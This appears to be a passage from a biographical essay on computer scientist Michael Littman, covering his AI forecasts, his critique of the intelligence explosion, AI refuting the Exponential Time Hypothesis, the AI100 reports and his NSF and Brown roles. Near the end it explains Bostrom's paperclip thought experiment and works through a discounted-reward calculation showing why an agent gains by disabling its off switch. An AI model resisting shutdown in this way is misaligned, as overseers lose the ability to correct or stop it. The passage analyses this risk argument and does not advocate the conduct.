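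Littman's timeline for human-level AI now looks too long. He gave it no more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2050. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on the research blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. The AI failed on more than 90% of the problems it was given, and mathematics is only one part of human intelligence, so this does not settle the forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with such low odds for the next 23 years. Fortnow recalls in another post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that in 2022 he too thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. Less than five years later, AI was finding the proofs itself.

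### "Purely science fiction"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful AI, published an open letter on the field's future, which prompted alarming headlines. Littman replied that month in a Live Science article, *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humanity was "purely science fiction". He did worry about nearer risks, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy or power grids overreacting to fluctuations.

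Littman disputed the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that an AI as able as humans would rapidly improve itself far beyond them, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence* (2014). Littman traced the idea to the exponential growth in computer speed. He argued that this growth could not continue unchecked because someone has to build the faster machines, production costs also rise exponentially, and quantum physics limits how quickly a transistor can work.

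These are reasons to expect a slower explosion, or one that eventually stops, but they don't show that it would stop near the human level. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence in a small, efficient device. An AI can also improve by finding better algorithms for the hardware it already has.

Littman's other main argument, drawn from his own field, was that most computational problems people associate with human intelligence are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in general. He mistakenly gave factoring large numbers as an example. Factoring is in NP, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete (one of the hardest problems in NP), and most theorists doubt it. The argument doesn't depend on this example, since many planning problems are NP-complete, as he had himself proved.

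The larger difficulty is that a machine can outdo people without solving every case of a problem quickly and exactly, which people can't do either. Littman says in the essay that people "cheat" by thinking about a simplified model of the world, but a machine can do the same, perhaps with a more accurate model and far more computing power. His own crossword program, PROVERB, similarly used approximations to do well on daily puzzles, even though filling a grid from a list of words is NP-complete in general.

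The essay adds that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself. This may be true of the whole world in full detail, but a planner only has to predict the parts that matter to it, and predict them better than its competitors do.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Since then, AI has shown that 3-SAT, one of the standard NP-complete problems, is easier than most theorists thought. The input is a list of conditions on n variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps. Researchers gradually found algorithms that take c^n steps, with smaller and smaller values of c. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, implies that c can't fall below some fixed limit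 greater than 1.

OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, where O hides a constant multiplier. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so for large enough inputs the algorithm beats c^n for every c above 1. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, which appears in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs.

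In the interview with Kruel, Littman added to his 2050 forecast that he also thought P = NP in that year, meaning every NP problem would turn out to have a polynomial-time algorithm. He later explained that he was mostly joking, but that he had once plotted the best known c for 3-SAT over time and found that a straight line through the points fell below 1 in 2050.

c cannot fall below 1, because the algorithm would then take less time on longer inputs and eventually too little to read them. It can get arbitrarily close to 1, and did in 2026, 24 years ahead of his line. That leaves P versus NP open, because a running time such as 2^√n is eventually smaller than c^n for every c above 1 but still grows faster than any polynomial. Littman himself gave the graph little weight.

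The refutation does little to weaken his 2015 argument directly. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold. Fortnow notes that the refutation also gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

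A more serious problem for Littman's argument is that AI has progressed so far without efficient algorithms for NP-complete problems. In his November post for Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems that need P = NP. He asks what people could do with it, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

### How far away, and what to do meanwhile

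By 2017 Littman was relying on a different argument. Jeff Kaufman, who was trying to assess the risk from superintelligence, summarises their discussion in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). Littman thought people would probably build machines as smart as humans eventually, but that this would take many conceptual breakthroughs. He didn't believe deep neural networks and reinforcement learning could reach that level without new ideas about how intelligence works. Working with deep learning had made him less impressed with it, because results often depended on several settings being in just the right range. He concluded that nobody could yet do productive work on superintelligence risk.

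The AI systems of 2026 still rely on deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, which have gone much further than Littman expected. In his defence, important new ideas have emerged since. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, only a month before the conversation. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had worked on PROVERB as a student. But if these were the breakthroughs Littman had in mind, they came quickly, and his case for waiting depended on them being far off.

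It also depended on advanced AI being unlike present systems. Littman told Kaufman that getting better at specifying what we care about was a great research problem, and one he was working on. He didn't think it would help with long-term safety, though, because nobody knew what human-level AI would look like. Research on today's systems can be useful preparation if human-level AI grows out of current methods. Kaufman asked him to suppose that it would, but Littman found this hard to imagine. He guessed that even then he wouldn't rank loss of control among the most urgent problems, though he was very unsure.

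Littman's criticism of how people studied the risk was stronger. He thought they made self-consistent deductions without testing them against the world, so they couldn't tell whether they were making progress. In a follow-up email, he said that extrapolation works in physics, but that it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity and assume that more computation would produce much more of it. But if the science of intelligence was as immature as he said, he also had little basis for ruling out that more computation would produce much more intelligence.

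### The AI100 report

Littman made his next major public statement on AI collectively, through the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which is run from Stanford and publishes a report every five years. The first report, in 2016, concentrated on North American cities. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) acknowledge that a rushed schedule had left the panel less diverse in geography and fields than they wanted.

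The committee in charge of the second AI100 report held two workshops in 2019, one on predicting human behaviour and one on AI in caregiving, and then recruited Littman as the report's chair. He was the committee's first choice, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*. Peter Stone, who chaired the committee, cited Littman's expertise, his skill and interest in reaching the public, and his ability to reconcile different views.

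The panel had 17 members, about half of them with expertise in social issues. It started work in the autumn of 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) answers 14 questions. Two came from the workshops, and the other 12 are "standing questions" that later panels could answer again so that readers can follow changes over time. Littman told the Herald there was less conflict than he had expected. Military AI was among the most disputed topics, as some members saw benefits and others wanted a ban.

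In a report released in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the panel concluded that AI had reached a turning point. Stanford HAI, which administers the study, said that substantial advances in language processing, computer vision and pattern recognition had brought AI into people's daily lives.

AI100's *What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) concentrated on harms that were already happening. It warned against "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can cure any social problem, and against treating a statistical prediction about a person as a certainty, for example in criminal sentencing. It also discussed discrimination in medicine and disinformation. One example was an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers had excluded race from the data but had it predict each patient's future costs. Black patients cost the health system $1,800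 a year less on average than other patients with the same medical needs, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed.

The panel took up the concern that Littman had called science fiction in 2015. It wrote that losing meaningful control over AI systems becomes more worrying as they grow more capable and society relies on them more, and it pointed to research on making them less dependent on objectives that people can easily misspecify. But the report gave this only a few sentences, and because 17 people wrote it, it is weak evidence that Littman, the panel's chair, had changed his mind.

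Littman himself spoke to the Herald about technology already in use. He said that developers had mostly meant well when they built recommendation algorithms, but that these had become "a little bit monstrous" and that this was hard to undo. He had once worked on a proposal for robots to help people live at home for longer, when he felt researchers were pushing to release new applications as fast as possible. He now saw the issue as more complex and wanted people with many kinds of expertise to take the time to introduce AI thoughtfully.

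## NSF, Brown's AI office and recent views, 2022–2026

In 2022 Littman became director of the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much of the country's basic research. IIS is the main source of NSF's AI grants. Brown CS announced in May that he would serve for two years and keep his position at Brown. He started in July and stayed for three years.

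### Running the division

IIS was one of four units in NSF's computing directorate. According to NSF, it covered AI, data management, assistive technologies and human-centred computing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, according to Brown University's *Michael Littman Appointed as Brown’s Inaugural Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some of this went to fields other than AI, such as computational neuroscience and computer graphics. Other parts of NSF also funded AI. NSF's budget request for 2026 puts the whole computing directorate's AI spending for 2024 at about $342 million.

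Outside researchers normally review NSF grant proposals, and a programme officer weighs the reviews and recommends which proposals to fund. The division director usually gives final approval to those recommendations, as Eos explains in *NSF plans to abolish divisions*, and a separate office then issues the grants. The director can also shape the division's priorities and its partnerships with other agencies. But Congress decides how much money NSF gets, and a director on loan from a university has to stay out of decisions about that university's proposals.

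Before he started at NSF, Littman told Brown CS that AI researchers were now putting their ideas into the world, so they had a responsibility to make sure the influence wasn't negative. He said NSF could help by funding people who study such questions productively. According to the announcement, this might also mean changing how NSF handles proposals and awards.

He told Baek that when he started, he thought he had "missed the really exciting time". He had thought AI's big year was 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after he started.

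### The 2023 research plan

On his first day, Littman learned that he was a co-chair of the federal working group on AI research and development, and that the co-chairs were responsible for writing the government's research plan. The other two co-chairs came from the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* in May 2023. Its writing team had 27 members from across the government, including NASA and the Department of Agriculture. Ten worked at NIST, and Littman was the only one from NSF. The team reused text from the 2016 and 2019 plans and revised it after agencies evaluated the 2019 version and the public sent in comments.

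The team judged that the eight strategies from 2019 were still broadly valid. It added a ninth, on international collaboration. This covers joint research on problems such as health care and environmental sustainability, as well as international guidelines and standards for AI. The first strategy, on long-term research, now included measuring and managing the risks of generative AI.

Two of the older strategies relate to concerns Littman had raised before he took the job. The third, on ethical, legal and social effects, calls for research on making AI systems explainable, protecting privacy by design, and measuring fairness, bias and accountability. The summary of the fourth, on safety and security, calls for better ways to test and verify that a system works correctly, and to protect it from cyberattacks and corrupted data. The plan gives four pages to the third strategy and two to the fourth.

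This fits what Littman had told Brown CS, but it is weak evidence of his influence, since both strategies existed before he arrived. The plan also set priorities without providing funding, so each agency had to pay for the work from its own budget.

His job included explaining NSF's strategy to congressional staff at the Capitol. They looked so much like his students that he slipped into lecturing and made a few jokes. The head of the computing directorate warned him against joking, because someone could easily quote a joke out of context.

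### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI on October 30, 2023. It gave NSF many tasks, the most urgent of which was to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days. The resource gives researchers access to computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. NSF also had to set up at least four more national AI research institutes, fund a regional innovation programme with an emphasis on AI, start a research network on privacy, give priority to AI education, and help the State Department write a Global AI Research Agenda, a plan for research with other countries.

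NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). Brown doesn't list the pilot among Littman's achievements, but it credits him with two other parts of the work, as a lead author of the Global AI Research Agenda and as the leader of EducateAI, NSF's AI education initiative. Brown also says he helped establish an institute that uses AI to identify and support children with speech and learning delays.

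President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Littman told Baek the next month that this had "more or less taken off the table" something his colleagues had spent about two years trying to follow up. (The order itself had been in force for less than fifteen months.)

There was also a federal hiring freeze. NSF had been about to interview candidates for Littman's job, but had to wait until at least the following January. He said he no longer knew which of his priorities for his last months still made sense, because every day brought a new demand that the agency had to deal with first. He called it "nonstop whack-a-mole". He thought AI would remain a priority for the administration, but said that staff who had dedicated their lives to supporting research felt they were the target.

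By then he hoped to finish two smaller projects, a roadmap of NSF's AI work to help newcomers to the agency and a set of AI lessons for its non-specialist staff.

Some of the work under the order outlasted it. The research resource was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent and has created a centre to run it. In 2025, however, the government began asking for comments on a new plan to replace the 2023 one.

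### What became of IIS

On May 8, 2025, less than two months before Littman left, NSF staff learned that the agency would abolish all 37 of its divisions. The division directors would lose their titles and might have to move to other jobs, Mervis reported in *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions* (2025).

The administration did not want to cut back AI. It planned to replace NSF's divisions with clusters in five fields, including AI, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Trump officials take steps toward a radically different NSF*. But NSF would rely much less on scientists on leave from their universities, as Littman had been, when choosing what to fund. The 2026 budget request also proposed cutting the computing directorate's AI spending by 17%, to $285 million, while raising the biology directorate's from $20 million to $50 million.

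The change reached the computing directorate with a restructuring that NSF announced on December 15, 2025. In a letter to researchers, NSF (2026) said that six thematic sections had replaced the directorate's old divisions. IIS is not among them. Its subjects seem to be spread across at least three: Computing and AI Foundations; Human-Centered Computing and Education; and Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems. NSF said researchers would still find their familiar funding programmes in the new structure. It also gave programme officers more freedom to decide how many outside reviews a proposal needs.

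The job of IIS director therefore no longer exists, and anyone who succeeded Littman could have held it for only about six months. NSF's current organisation page also uses "SI" or "super intelligence" in places where an older version used "artificial intelligence".

### Associate provost for AI

Brown advertised for its first associate provost for artificial intelligence in April 2024, and Littman applied in October. The provost, Francis Doyle, announced Littman's appointment on December 4. Littman began planning in January 2025 and took up the post on July 1. He divides his time between the provost's office and the computer science department.

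The job covers five areas: research, teaching, operations, policy and communications. In research, for example, he coordinates AI projects across campus and helps raise outside money for them. In operations, he advises administrative offices on whether and how to use AI. He also leads a committee that is meant to keep the academic and administrative plans consistent.

Littman said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Singer, unicycler and computer scientist* that no comparable university had a post like his, so he had no model to follow. He wanted departments to learn from each other's uses of AI instead of each starting from nothing, and he didn't want to impose AI on anyone.

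After his return, Littman gave Wright a broader reason for the work in *A chat with Brown University's new AI administrator*. He said that a campus is like a small town, with places to eat, a police force, shops and health services, and that Brown can try AI in all of these and tell everyone else what worked and what didn't. This is a sensible way to find practical problems early, but the people on campus are largely students at a selective university, and an AI service that suits them may not suit a hospital's elderly patients.

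He also told Wright that chatbots let people explain a task to a computer in ordinary words. Until recently, most people could not tell computers what to do because programming languages are so exacting. Giving people that ability was the aim of his book *Code to Joy*, but chatbots also weaken the book's case for learning to program, since they offer an easier way to get much of the same benefit.

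The most visible result so far is a report on generative AI in teaching. Doyle set up the committee behind it in March 2025, before Littman took up his post. Its 13 members included a chemist, a librarian and a medical educator, and Littman chaired it with Eric Kaldor of Brown's teaching centre. The committee delivered a draft in February 2026 and, after consulting staff and faculty, published Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) that July.

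The committee found that students and faculty had been using generative AI at an accelerating rate since 2024. According to Brown University (2026), most students reported using it in their studies, and many of these worried that it was harming their thinking in the long run. Many faculty members shared this worry, yet many syllabuses did not make clear what students could use AI for. The student findings come from those who responded to a request for feedback, so the true share of users could be higher or lower. They also can't show whether AI harms students' thinking, only that students fear it does.

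The committee recommended publishing guidelines at once, then updating the academic codes, and eventually agreeing on standards with other universities. In August an enlarged committee offered faculty sample syllabus statements. So far the work has produced optional advice for instructors, though Brown planned to spend the autumn discussing whether it should also have one basic policy for every course.

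Littman shared the 2024 AAAI/EAAI Patrick Henry Winston Outstanding Educator Award with Charles Isbell, with whom he had taught machine learning online to thousands of students. In 2026 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him as one of 250 new members (Brown CS, *Michael Littman Has Been Elected To The American Academy*).

### Where reinforcement learning works

When Scallan asked Littman in October 2026 how his field had changed, he said that researchers now apply a lot of computing power to a problem and see how well it works. This has solved some hard problems, such as Go and video games, but to him the field still doesn't feel solved. In his view, neural networks have made the old questions "more solved in a practical sense" without making them better understood.

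His main complaint was that a system needs data on almost every possibility before it makes reasonable decisions, and that it doesn't make the creative leaps that animals do. Littman disagrees with colleagues who think more examples will fix this, because there are too many situations for any collection of examples to cover. He thinks a system also needs reinforcement learning, so that it can adjust to the results of its own decisions.

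This can already happen in mathematics. An AI writes a proof, a computer checks it, and the result serves as the reward. The check takes few resources and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a wrong proof does no damage, so the AI can fail many times and learn from every attempt. Littman called this "quite effective".

A robot in someone's home has none of these advantages. Each attempt takes real time, a mistake can break something, and every house is different. Researchers are trying to speed up learning by filling warehouses with robots that practise at once, but Littman thinks this is too slow and that there are too many special cases. His exploration methods from Rutgers had the same trouble with robots.

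The distinction between the two cases is a good one and helps explain why AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in housework. But a robot may not need to gather all its experience in real houses. It can practise in a simulated one, where attempts are fast and nothing real gets broken. How much this helps depends on how closely the simulation matches real floors, cupboards and pets, and on how much of what the robot learns in one house applies in the next.

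His remark about creative leaps is harder to defend. In the same month the interview appeared, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. An AI that finds proofs that had eluded mathematicians is doing more than choosing among possibilities it has already seen. Littman was thinking of how animals get around in the world, though, and he may well be right about that.

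### Risk and the 2026 AI100 report

Littman seems to have said little in public about catastrophic risk since 2022, apart from one joke. Soon after he arrived at NSF, a colleague complained that his office was bare, so he used the image generator DALL-E to make a picture of a globe made of paper clips and put it up.

The joke refers to a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, which Littman explained to Baek. In it, a powerful AI's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips. Then it turns their bodies, the Earth and much of the solar system into paper clips.

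The step about the off switch follows from the mathematics of Littman's field. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every time step and discounts later rewards by γ = 0.9. If it runs for ever, its total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If there is a 10% chance after each time step that someone will switch it off for good, the expected total falls to 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Disabling the switch therefore gives the highest expected total, provided that doing so loses less than about 4.7 in reward, even if nobody has programmed the machine to preserve itself.

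Littman's joke about getting a picture for his wall without an apocalypse has no bearing on Bostrom's argument, which is about a machine that plans far ahead and can carry out its plans. DALL-E makes one image and stops. It gets no reward from future paper clips and can't act in the world. The joke suggests that the argument didn't worry Littman much in 2022, but it doesn't show what he thinks of it now.

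AI100, the Stanford study whose 2021 panel Littman chaired, published its next report on November 10, 2026. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, chaired the study's standing committee for this edition, according to AI100 and the university, although some biographical notes give Littman that role. The committee commissioned the report, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford led the panel that wrote it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*. Brown CS credits Littman only with the 2021 edition.

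*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the 12 main conclusions of Wooldridge's 12-member panel. One is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging. In 2015 Littman had used almost the same words to dismiss the idea that machines might enslave or destroy humanity. The panel didn't specify which risks it meant, so it wasn't necessarily replying to him. But another conclusion is that powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world harm through cybersecurity, and a third is that military AI has gone from speculation to a transformative force in wars.

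Like its predecessor, the panel also considered existing harms. It found that people can no longer trust photographs and recordings as evidence, and that the public has had little say in how companies develop and use AI.

The panel partly agreed with Littman about data. It attributed the main advances of the past five years to scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power. New, high-quality data is now running short (Constantin, 2026, in *Stanford AI100 report*), and the computing has become too expensive. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for a model to reason before it answers.

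The panel did not conclude that progress would slow, however. It wrote that few people in 2021 had predicted where AI would be by 2026, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. It warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.
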